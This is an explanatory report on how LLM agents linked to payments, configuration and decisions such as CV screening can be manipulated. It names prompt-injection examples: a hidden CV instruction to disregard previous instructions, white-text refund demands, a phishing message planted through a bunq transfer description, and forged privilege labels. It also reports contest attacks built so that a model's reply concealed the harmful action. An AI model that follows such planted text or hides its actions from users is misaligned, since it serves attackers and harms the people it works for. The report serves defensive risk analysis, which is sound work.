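# Operational risks of language models connected to configuration changes, financial transactions and automated decisions

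## How a model's output becomes an action

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, after which it can summarise a contract, answer a question or write code. On its own, it changes nothing except what appears on a screen. Organisations have connected such models to other software, so a model's output can change a server's settings, pay a supplier or reject an application.

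Outsiders write much of the text that these systems work from, including suppliers' invoices, applicants' CVs and web pages that anyone can write. The operational risk is that an outsider could word this text to control what the system does. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to use such systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

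### What the model receives

Each time a model runs, software assembles a text, called the context, and passes it to the model. The context usually opens with the system prompt, in which the operator, the organisation running the service, describes the model's job. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a helpful financial assistant and answer concisely. The user's request comes next.

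The context often also includes retrieved content, which is text the system fetches while the model is in use, such as documents, web pages, emails, logs and database records. In an example from NIST, a user asks a financial assistant about a company's income and then its cash flow, and the software adds documents on the company's results from a database. The model can then answer using figures that were not in its training data.

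The model receives the assembled context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, even though a person could tell its parts apart. It then computes which token is likely to come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with a conventional database. A programmer can separate a database's commands from its stored values so strictly that the database engine will never run a value as a command, whatever a visitor types into a web form. A language model has no such separation. Developers can mark which passages are data and train models to give the operator's words priority, but David C regards these measures as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it.

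### Tools and agents

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a payment interface, a database query or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The context describes each tool and the values it needs, known as arguments. When the model's output names a tool and supplies its arguments, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context.

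An agent is a language model that can call tools and so change something outside the conversation. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent more loosely, as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which includes a model that only searches the web. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that perceives its environment, keeps track of its state over several turns, plans sequences of actions towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. The last condition matters most for operational risk, because even a simple system that remembers nothing from one day to the next can pay the wrong company.

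*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop formally. At round *k*, the model receives the context *c*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, which consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the record of earlier rounds. It selects an action *a*<sub>*k*</sub>, which is either to stop or to call a tool *t* with arguments *x*. A separate program, the executor, runs the call on the current state of the world, *s*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. The call returns an observation *y*<sub>*k*</sub> and leaves the world in state *s*<sub>*k*</sub>. Software then adds the round to the context, which becomes *c*<sub>*k*</sub>, and the next round begins.

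As the notation shows, the model only writes the call, and the executor carries it out with whatever credentials the organisation has provided. Credentials and tools together determine the agent's authority, meaning what it can do regardless of its instructions. An instruction in the system prompt never to pay more than £5,000 does not reduce that authority if the payment tool accepts any amount.

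The notation also shows that observations accumulate, so a sentence from the first document is still in the context when the model selects its fifth action.

### One invoice, from email to payment

Microsoft's accounting product Business Central includes an agent for accounts payable, the office that pays suppliers' bills. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes the steps from a supplier's email to a purchase invoice in the firm's books. The hypothetical example below follows much the same steps but adds a payment at the end.

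A stationer, Harrow Paper, emails a firm a PDF invoice for £1,840. A clerk asks the agent to process the morning's post. (Microsoft's agent starts without a request when an email with a PDF arrives.) A text-recognition program turns the PDF into plain text, including the supplier's name and tax number, the items, the total and the bank details. The software then places this text in the model's context.

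The model's first output is a call to the supplier-lookup tool with Harrow's tax number as the argument. The executor queries the firm's register and returns Harrow's record, which includes the bank account on file. The two accounts match. The model's second output is a call to the payment-proposal tool with the amount, the account, the due date and a one-sentence explanation. A supervisor opens the proposal, compares it with the invoice and approves it, and the bank sends the money. The model then writes a short report to the clerk and stops.

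By the end of the run the context holds text from several hands:

| Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The firm, or the company that sold it the software |
| Tool descriptions | The software company, or another company whose tool the firm added |
| Request | The clerk |
| Email and invoice | Harrow Paper, or someone using its name |
| Supplier record | The firm's staff, partly from details that Harrow gave them |
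| Tool calls and explanation | The model, partly by copying from the invoice |

Outside text reaches the model's context directly through Harrow's invoice, and it can also get there through the supplier register. When Microsoft's agent finds no matching supplier, a supervisor can tell it to create a new record, which it fills in from the invoice. The agent blocks that record until a person has reviewed it. Once someone lifts the block, the sender's details are in the firm's own register, and later runs will retrieve them as internal data.

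### What an output can change

A configuration change alters a setting, a permission, a software version or a piece of infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that has permission to write almost anywhere in the file systems of a company's devices so that it can install security patches.

A financial transaction moves money or commits someone to pay it. The same guidance describes a procurement agent with access to financial systems, email and contracts. Firms give an agent such broad access so that staff don't have to stop at each step, but the access covers far more than paying any one bill.

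In an automated decision, the model's output decides an outcome for a person or a case. David C describes a recruiter's system in which a model scores whether each CV meets the requirements. The output may be a single number that triggers no payment or configuration change, but it still determines whether an applicant gets an interview.

One action can belong to more than one of these kinds. A refund decides a customer's complaint and moves money. If an agent replaces the bank account in Harrow's record, no money leaves the firm that day, but every later payment goes to the new account.

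### Prompt injection and ordinary error

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means supplying text that makes a model follow the text's writer instead of the people entitled to direct it. NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who carries out the attack. In the direct form, the user types the text into the system. In the indirect form, someone else plants the text in content that the model will later retrieve. The user in that case has made a legitimate request and is often the one harmed.

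Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when researchers assumed the attacker would be the person typing. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built on GPT-4.

An attacker needs little access to a system like the recruiter's. An applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to disregard its previous instructions and approve the candidate, and the recruiter's own software passes that line to the model. A command inside retrieved content is called an embedded instruction. Many are innocent, such as Harrow Paper's request that customers quote the invoice number with their payment.

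An attacker can also use false evidence, which is planted content that contains no commands but misstates the facts so that a harmful action looks correct. One example is a forged invoice with a changed account number, which is common in ordinary invoice fraud. A model that follows its operator's instructions exactly can still propose paying the forger.

An output is manipulated when someone without the right to direct the system has steered it, by either method. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) distinguishes two forms of manipulated action. The agent may call a tool that the request never implied, such as sending an email when the user asked for a summary of one. Or it may call the expected tool with altered arguments, such as deleting a system directory when the user asked it to delete a temporary folder. In the invoice run, a changed account number in the payment proposal would be an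 altered argument. It would probably be harder to notice than a stray email, because the supervisor was expecting a payment to Harrow.

Models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* warns that the agent's supplier matches can be inaccurate. The agent looks first for an exact registration number, but it can also match by similarity of name and address, or by an AI search of past transactions. So it might mistake Harrow Paper for Harrow Print and draft the invoice against the wrong company. To a supervisor, this could look the same as a manipulated output. But an ordinary mismatch credits another firm on the books, whereas an attacker chooses the account and can adjust the text and try again if the first attempt fails.

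Wen and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by comparing the sequence of actions and observations an agent produces when every document is clean with the sequence it produces for the same request when one document contains an injected instruction. If the two diverge, an injection has occurred. Using this definition as a test requires care, because the same model does not always produce the same output for the same request. Gong and Deng's defence checks an agent's calls against a plan that a separate component draws up from the user's request alone. They had to allow for harmless mismatches, such as the planner and agent writing the same date in slightly different forms. An investigator would therefore have to run both versions several times before blaming the document, and would need to know which passage to remove.

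### How an output takes effect

A model's output can affect the world through a person who acts on it. The model summarises Harrow's invoice, and the clerk reads the summary and types the payment into the bank's website. The model has no authority over money. Gong and Deng exclude text that merely misleads a user from their study because, they argue, unauthorised actions carry a much higher risk of irreversible damage. That is reasonable for a defence that inspects tool calls, but a clerk who copies a false account number from a summary loses the same sum as a model that sends the payment itself.

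At the other extreme, software executes the output immediately. NIST describes applications that build a command from a model's output and run it "without any human supervision". The supplier lookup in the invoice run works this way, as database queries commonly do, because nobody wants to approve each one. A firm can connect a payment tool or a server's settings the same way, in which case people see a payment or change only after it has happened.

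Approval lies between these, with the model preparing an action and a person approving or stopping it. According to Microsoft, the Payables Agent only creates drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. The supervisor sees the drafted fields with notes explaining the agent's reasons, and can compare the fields with the data from the PDF. That comparison will catch a copying mistake but not a false account number that was already in the PDF. The notes also come from the system whose work the supervisor is checking.

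The amount of human review can also change over time. Microsoft makes the review of invoice details depend partly on the firm's settings and partly on the agent's confidence in its suggestions. It also plans to make optional some steps that were compulsory in the public preview. A firm that later turns off such a step may keep using the same model, tools and mailbox, but with one fewer person checking the invoice before it is entered in the books.

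## What makes a manipulated output costly

The damage from a manipulated output depends largely on the deployment, meaning the tools, permissions, data sources and checks that an organisation puts around the model. For example, a forged invoice can cost a firm the full amount within seconds if its model pays suppliers without approval, but it does little harm if the model only files PDFs.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), assesses risk by the likelihood and severity of a failure and lists factors that affect each. For manipulated outputs, these properties of a deployment matter most: the agent's authority, whether its action can be undone, how long people take to notice the action, how many cases one planted text reaches, who can write to the content the agent retrieves, and whether an independent check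 comes before the action.

### Six properties of a deployment

An agent can directly do only what its authority allows. IMDA contrasts an agent that chooses among a few predefined tools with one that operates a computer through its screen and can do almost anything a person could with a mouse and keyboard. In a payables office, the first might have a single payment tool that rejects any sum above £5,000. The second might have the firm's online banking open in a browser, where one forged invoice could cost the firm everything in the account. An agent with broad credentials can also delete live data, as one did at the software company PocketOS.

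Some actions are easier to undo than others. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read. IMDA adds that contracts and sales are hard to reverse because they create obligations to someone else.

Banks can sometimes freeze a payment and return the money, but not always. In February 2026 fraudsters posing as the chief executive of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo persuaded the president of Fideuram, its private-banking arm, to have €95 million sent abroad. According to Infostart's *„Rettentő drága” beszélgetést folytatott az AI egy európai bankkal* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Reuters report, the bank's systems flagged the unusual transfers, and an international effort recovered about €53 million. The other €42 million or so disappeared into a chain of foreign accounts. The fraudsters deceived a person, but a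 payment sent by an AI agent goes through the same banks and is just as hard to recall.

Recovery depends on how soon someone notices the change. If an agent enters a wrong address for a web server, the site goes down and people complain within minutes. But opening a port in a firewall doesn't disrupt anything, so an intruder may find the open port before the operators do.

Attackers can also word their text to delay discovery. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took a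 harmful action, its reply also met the contest's conditions about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. An agent's log would normally record the action, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

A manipulated text affects more cases the more often the system retrieves it. The agent reads a forged invoice in only one run, so a clerk who catches it ends the attack. But the agent retrieves the firm's payment policy for every invoice, so a false sentence in that policy affects every supplier until someone corrects it.

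The policy is harder to corrupt, though, because fewer people can edit it. IMDA makes a similar comparison between an agent that reads only a knowledge base maintained by trusted staff and one that reads the open web. An attacker needs a staff account or a dishonest employee to reach the first agent, while a web page may be enough to reach the second. Internal records can also contain outsiders' text, as Harrow Paper's supplier record does. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping an organisation's workflows to see where untrusted data can travel.

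An independent check tests a proposed action in a way that an attacker's text cannot influence. Suppose two firms require approval for every payment. At the first, a supervisor only compares the payment proposal with the invoice, so a forged invoice passes. At the second, the payment software uses an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted recipients, which staff compile by phoning each supplier on a number they already have. The software rejects payments to the forger's account regardless of what is on the invoice.

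Whether a confirmation call protects against fraud depends on who makes it. Fideuram's president received a call confirming the request, apparently from a senior lawyer at a large firm, but it came from the fraudsters, who had used AI to imitate the lawyer's voice.

The Singapore company Dayos sorts its internal IT work along these lines. According to IMDA, it scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments (releases of software into live use).

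Dayos considers the automated requests fully reversible and has a reviewer audit a sample biweekly. That seems right for an honest mistake, but less so for an attack. If an impostor obtains a password reset, an engineer can reset the password again but cannot undo what the impostor read or sent in the meantime. The three questions also omit who wrote the request, which is probably the most important thing to know about a password reset.

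### Estimating the expected loss

A simple expression combines these properties:

Expected loss per month = runs × share containing planted text × compliance rate × share of actions that pass the checks × damage left after recovery

A run is one task, such as processing one invoice. The compliance rate is the share of trials in which a model acts on an embedded instruction it should have ignored. Each later factor applies only to the cases that remain after the earlier ones, so the fourth is the share of manipulated actions that pass the checks. Damage left after recovery is the victim's remaining loss once people have reversed whatever they can. For Fideuram, this was about €42 million rather than €95 million.

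The share of runs that contain planted text depends on who can write to the content the model retrieves and how many cases their text reaches. The share of actions that go through depends on independent checks. The damage depends on how much authority the system has, whether its actions can be reversed and how long it takes someone to notice the problem. How often the model follows planted instructions depends mainly on the model itself, so an organisation that cannot retrain its model can still change most of these factors.

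The table works through three deployments. All the input figures are invented.

| | Payments | Configuration changes | Applicant screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a month | 10,000 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Share containing planted text | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Compliance rate | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Share of actions that pass the checks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Manipulated actions that take effect, a month | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 |
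| Damage left after recovery, each | €40,000 | €2,000,000 | Falls on other people |
| Expected loss a month | €4,000 | €40,000 | 10 wrong decisions |

Of the 10,000 payment runs each month, 0.1%, or ten, contain planted text. The model complies in 2% of those, or 0.2 a month, and half of the resulting payments pass the checks. That leaves 0.1 payments a month, or one every ten months. At €40,000 each, the average loss is €4,000 a month.

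Manipulated configuration changes take effect only a fifth as often, about once in four years, but they cost ten times as much on average. The average can mislead a manager who watches monthly accounts, because the firm loses nothing in nearly every month and €2 million in the month when such a change takes effect. With these figures, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about one in five.

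The screening column has no total in euros because the employer may lose very little. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV gets an interview, and someone better qualified may lose one without ever learning why. An estimate that counted only the employer's losses could be close to zero even with ten wrong decisions a month. Any such estimate should therefore state whose losses it counts.

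Because the expression is a product, cutting any factor tenfold has the same effect. In the payments example, lowering the model's compliance rate to 0.002 would reduce the loss to €400 a month, as would checks that let through 5% of manipulated payments instead of half. But the factors are not always independent. Gong and Deng found that an agent followed planted instructions to steal data more often than instructions to cause direct harm, and they attribute the difference to safety training. (They had told the agent to obey commands in tool results, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.) A firm that multiplies an average compliance rate by its worst possible damage could therefore overstate its loss.

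### Adaptive attackers and shared models

One objection to the expression is that its rates describe past attacks, while attackers adapt to the defences they find. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

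An attacker can repeat a failed attempt even without learning anything from it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports success rates for one attempt and for up to fifteen. The rate rose from 0.2% to 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and from 3.1% to 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts had been independent, the fifteen-attempt rates would have been about 3% and 38%. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that persistence helps less in some scenarios than in others. But a firm that used the single-attempt rate to estimate its risk would still understate its exposure to an attacker who makes up to fifteen attempts by a factor of six to ten.

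The rate at which models comply with injected instructions can also fall. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. However, a developer's result on its own test scenarios is weak evidence of how a model would fare against attackers who have a reason to look for new ones.

The share of runs containing planted text can change, and so can the compliance rate. Once a wording works, the attacker has a reason to send it more often and to more firms. If both rates rose tenfold in the invented payments example, the expected loss would rise from €4,000 to €400,000 a month. Attackers can also adapt to checks. They cannot get around a payment limit by changing the wording, but they can ask for smaller sums that stay under it.

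The expression therefore forecasts losses poorly and is more useful for comparing designs, particularly with the compliance rate set to 1, as if every planted instruction worked. In the invented examples, the loss then becomes €200,000 a month for payments and €400,000 for configuration changes. A firm that could not absorb those losses is relying on the model's resistance to planted instructions, and should reduce the agent's authority or add a check that doesn't depend on that resistance.

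The other objection is that an attack that works at one firm may work at others using the same model, so their losses can occur together. To test how well attacks carry over between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest on every model in it. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. An earlier contest report, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also found that a significant subset of attacks carried over between tasks and models with minimal changes.

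None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, transferred to Opus 4.5. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. A real attacker would first have to find out which tools a firm's agent has, which is easier when many firms buy the same product.

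Shared failures leave the average loss unchanged but change its timing. Suppose 100 firms each have the configuration risk in the table. If their incidents are independent, about two firms lose €2 million each in a typical month. If one text causes the incident at all 100 firms at once, nothing happens for about four years and then they lose €200 million. Both patterns average €4 million a month. An insurer could pay for the first out of its premiums, but the second might bankrupt it. Recovery would probably be slower too, because all 100 firms would need the same specialists in the same week.

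### Whether a read-only assistant is safe

Organisations often start with a read-only assistant, which can look up information and answer questions but cannot change anything. The argument for calling it safe is that a manipulated output does serious harm only through an action such as altering a record or moving money, which this assistant cannot take, and that the person reading a false or strange reply will notice the problem before acting on it.

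In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which their security firm, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a customer account at the Dutch bank bunq, with instructions hidden in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the software retrieved the description along with the rest. The assistant's reply then contained a phishing message designed to trick the customer into giving up information. It looked like a legitimate request from bunq to confirm the customer's identity again.

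Bunq's prompt injection filters caught a crude attempt, but the successful text resembled ordinary transaction data and contained none of the usual phrases about ignoring previous instructions. Vissers and Van hamme published the case in April 2026, after confirming with bunq that its changes had fixed the problem.

The security firm that ran and reported this controlled test sells software for monitoring AI agents. Its report gives no success rate and describes no customer who lost money, so it is good evidence that the attack route existed but weak evidence of how often an attacker could have used it. The report doesn't describe bunq's assistant as read-only, but the attack only required the assistant to retrieve transactions and display a reply, which any read-only assistant in a banking app could do.

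The assistant cannot alter a record if the engineers have built it correctly, but database permissions alone do not guarantee this. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes another bank's assistant whose replies could carry code that ran in the customer's logged-in session. That assistant could also trigger actions, but removing its tools would not have fixed the flaw, which lay in how the website displayed its replies. The bank fixed the display within two days of the report.

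At bunq, a manipulated output can cause harm through the customer's actions as well as the assistant's. IMDA correctly notes that an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, but a customer misled by the agent's output can still send money. Dang's *Prompt Injection*, an article for the Association of German Banks, says that such attacks can aim to persuade the reader to visit a fake website or disclose sensitive information.

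An ordinary phishing case suggests how much one believed message can cost. According to Security.NL's *Bunq moet slachtoffer van bankhelpdeskfraude 35.000 euro vergoeden*, a bunq customer received an email in late 2023 asking her to finish validating her account, and she entered her details on a fake site. A caller posing as a bunq employee then obtained her security code, linked his own phone to her account, raised the limits and took €50,000. Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ordered bunq to repay €35,000. The email made much the same request as the message in Blue41's test, although this case involved no AI assistant and the theft also required a convincing phone call.

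There is little reason to count the reader as an independent check when the attacker's text has shaped everything the reader sees. Customers learn to distrust emails that come from unfamiliar addresses and contain no details about them. In Blue41's test, the message appeared inside the bank's own app, in a reply to the customer's own question, and such a message can mention real transactions. The signs a careful person looks for would all make it seem legitimate. Blue41 did not measure how many customers would believe it.

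People do move money on a chatbot's suggestion. Security.NL's *Kifid* reports a dispute in which a customer asked bunq's chatbot how to stop a direct debit. She followed one of its suggestions and moved her balance to a savings account, then ran into a limit of two withdrawals a month. Nobody had attacked the system, and Kifid found that the chatbot had mentioned her two remaining withdrawals. Kifid rejected her claim for more than €8,000 because she had not shown that bunq's advice was wrong or incomplete, or that the bank had failed to help her. On a separate complaint about automated decision-making, it held that she, not the bank or the chatbot, had decided to move the money.

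Making an assistant read-only is still worthwhile because the attacker then has to persuade each victim separately, and the bank's normal payment checks still apply to whatever the victim does. But sending 10,000 transfers of €0.02 to reach victims would cost only €200, although a bank might notice so many from one sender. A planted sentence in a help article could reach far more people, since CX Today's *How bunq’s Finn Evolved From AI Search to a Multilingual Financial Assistant* reports bunq's figure that its assistant, Finn, handles about 97% of user support activity.

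Blue41 advises banks not to let assistants freely generate links or ask for passwords, and not to give them transaction descriptions that a question doesn't require. A false request for the customer's details is much harder to exploit if the customer has no link to follow.

### Common deployments compared

The ratings below are judgements about typical set-ups, and a particular firm's system could differ on any of them. A read-only bank assistant has little authority but takes in text from almost anyone. CV screening moves no money, but its errors may never be discovered.

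| Deployment | Authority | Undoing the harm | Time to notice | Cases one text reaches | Who can write | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal meetings | Low: produces text | Usually easy | Days | One meeting | Staff and guests | Usually none |
| Bank assistant that only answers questions | Low: displays text to customers | Hard once a customer has paid | Hours to weeks | One customer per transfer, or thousands through a help page | Anyone who can send a transfer | None on the reply; the bank's usual checks on payments |
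| Payables agent that drafts invoices | Medium: prepares payments and supplier records | Easy until the firm pays | Days to weeks | One invoice, or every later payment through a supplier record | Anyone who can email the firm | Strong only if staff confirm the account separately |
| Agent that pays suppliers without approval | High: moves money | Partial, if banks act quickly | Often weeks, when the real supplier complains | The same as for drafted invoices | Anyone who can email the firm | Payment limits and allowlists, where they exist |
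| Customer-service agent that grants refunds | Medium: moves small sums | Hard | Weeks | One complaint, though customers can repeat it | Any customer | Order records and a cap on refunds |
| Agent that changes production settings | High: can stop or expose systems | Easy for a setting, hard for leaked data | Minutes for an outage, months for a security gap | Every system that shares the setting | Staff, and outsiders whose text enters logs or tickets | Automated tests, if the agent cannot edit them |
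| CV screening | Medium: decides who gets an interview | Hard after someone else has the job | Possibly never | One applicant per CV | Any applicant | Often none |

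## Why models carry out instructions found in documents

Developers train language models to follow instructions, and a model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and an outsider's document as one sequence of tokens. The model can therefore follow instructions that the outsider wrote in the document. Developers cannot simply train models to ignore all instructions in documents, largely because agents need some of those instructions to do their work.

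### Three causes of the same wrong refund

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund claims. The agent reads each customer's message and attachments, retrieves the shop's refund policy from a shared folder, and can send money to their card. Under the current policy, customers have 30 days from delivery to return goods. A customer claims £180 for headphones she received 50 days ago, so the agent should refuse.

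The customer could attach a letter that contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any automated system to approve the claim in full. If the agent pays, it has followed an instruction from someone with no right to set the shop's rules.

The agent could also follow a genuine instruction that is out of date. Before Christmas, the shop's manager extended the return period to 60 days and saved the rule in the policy folder. The extension ended in January, but nobody deleted the file, so the agent could still apply it. The manager was authorized to direct the agent, and nobody attacked the system. The agent could also misapply a current rule meant for another situation, such as a 60-day return period for business customers only.

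The customer could instead supply false evidence, such as a forged courier receipt that gives the delivery date as 20 days ago. The receipt contains no instruction, and the agent applies the right rule correctly to a false date.

The shop loses £180 in each case, but the remedies differ. A model that ignored all instructions from customers would disregard the hidden line but still pay on the expired rule or the forged receipt. Staff can prevent the expired rule from being used by dating files and removing old ones. Someone has to ask the courier to catch the forgery. An investigator who searched only for injected commands would miss both the expired rule and the forgery, as well as false evidence that attackers plant in system logs.

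### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon has publicly described an error that began with an outdated document. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Fortune), reports that four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week in March 2026. During one, shoppers could not check out or see prices and account information for about six hours.

In its public response, Amazon acknowledged that in one of the recent incidents, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company did not identify the outage or describe the advice, so the six-hour failure may have had another cause.

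Amazon also says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed an engineer's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. Both explanations can be true, since the wiki explains the bad advice and the missing safeguard explains the size of the outage. Roytburg also cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon disputes the newspaper's coverage and says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

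The evidence is thin because it is mainly one sentence from a company defending its reputation. The tool also only gave advice, and a person made the change. An engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the old page directly. But someone who opens a wiki page can usually see when a colleague last edited it, and an AI tool's summary may leave that date out.

### The argument in four steps

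The refund desk illustrates a more general argument:

1. A useful agent must follow some instructions in documents, such as support tickets, company policies and runbooks (written repair procedures).
2. Whether an instruction binds the agent depends on who wrote it and for what purpose.
3. The text that reaches the model does not reliably show who wrote it or why.
4. So a model that follows instructions well will sometimes follow the wrong party's instructions.

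### Ignoring every instruction in a document

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) argues that when a developer tells a model to summarise or translate a text, nothing in the text can be a legitimate instruction. If a text to be translated contains an order to run a function, the model should translate the order. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues also assumed that every instruction the model met during web browsing or other tool use was illegitimate, and they built their browsing training data on that assumption.

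This approach would protect the refund desk from the customer's hidden line, but the agent also retrieves the shop's policy through a tool. The shop could copy the policy into the system prompt instead, and probably should if the rules fit on a single page. A company with hundreds of runbooks can't easily fit them all into every context, so its software has to retrieve the one that matches the fault, and the agent has to carry out the steps in it.

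Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model would be much worse at following instructions if it never followed lower-ranked text. For example, they consider a line on a website telling the reader to click for a basketball score a legitimate instruction, but a model trained to ignore all instructions on websites would disregard it. They list this blanket rule among the things to refine.

Anyone who can edit the policy file can decide which customers get paid. This is true even if, as a defender of the rule could reasonably say, the agent obeys only the clerk who asked it to apply the policy, and the policy itself is just information.

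### Ranking the sources

Developers may not need to work out who wrote every sentence and why if a fixed ranking of sources is good enough. Wallace and colleagues proposed such a ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, which places the system prompt above the user's messages and the user's messages above tool outputs.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, gave the parts different levels of priority, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. Robustness to attacks improved by up to 63% on their main tests. It also improved against injections through tools other than browsing, which the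 training had not covered. However, the model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to still work.

OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the four-rank policy as a formula. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*<sub>*i*</sub> be the responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, counting down from the top. Then:

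*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if any responses remain, and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> if none do.

At each rank, the model keeps only the responses that also satisfy the new instruction. If that would leave nothing, it ignores the instruction.

Suppose the shop caps refunds at £100 and a clerk asks the agent to settle the morning's claims. A customer's letter contains a line demanding £180. No response can satisfy both the cap and the demand, so the model ignores the demand. Another letter contains a line asking the agent to copy its reply to a second email address. This conflicts with neither the cap nor the clerk's request, so the model should comply if the formula is read literally. The 2024 definition was stricter, because under it the model should also reject instructions that were merely unrelated to the higher-ranked ones.

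Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts involving simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote an attack, tried it on the model in training and revised it, while a short program checked whether the response had broken the rule. Then 127 paid workers tried to break the same kinds of rule. They succeeded on 11.7% of tasks with the trained model and 36.2% with the original. This is a large improvement, though OpenAI ran the test itself and real refund policies are less clear-cut than a rule to keep a PIN secret. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the improved one, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed.

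A ranking by role also reflects the channel through which text arrived, which may be a poor guide to who wrote it. The refund policy and the forged receipt can both reach the model as tool output, at the lowest rank. Chu attributes all the surveyed attacks on agents' tool use to "principal trust inversion", in which an agent treats tool output as authoritative although it comes from the least trusted source. That fits the hidden line in the customer's letter, but the agent is supposed to treat the refund policy as authoritative, and the policy also came through a tool.

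More ranks could separate the two. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with five ranks. But models may find finer rankings much harder to follow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7% on conflicts among many ranks, when at least about 80% should have been attainable. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. Stronger models released since then may do better. Adding ranks would not help with the expired Christmas rule, because its author had the right rank and the rule had stopped applying.

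### Marking untrusted text

The third premise looks weaker when software labels the text. The software that assembles the context can mark which passages came from the customer's letter and which from the policy folder. Wen and colleagues describe spotlighting, which marks untrusted text with delimiters or encodes it in a distinctive way. Other methods train the model to follow instructions in one part of the context and ignore them in another. David C agrees that marking can make injection harder, and notes that even simple tags around outside content can help.

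Attackers can also take advantage of labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn to give more weight to text with a privileged label, partly through deliberate training and partly because the conversations in their training data mostly show assistants obeying system prompts. Researchers have exploited this by forging such labels inside tool output. Developers can also give untrusted text too much weight by accident. Wallace and colleagues observe that developers typically put a command to summarise and the text to summarise in a single message, which gives the text the same rank as the command even if a stranger wrote it.

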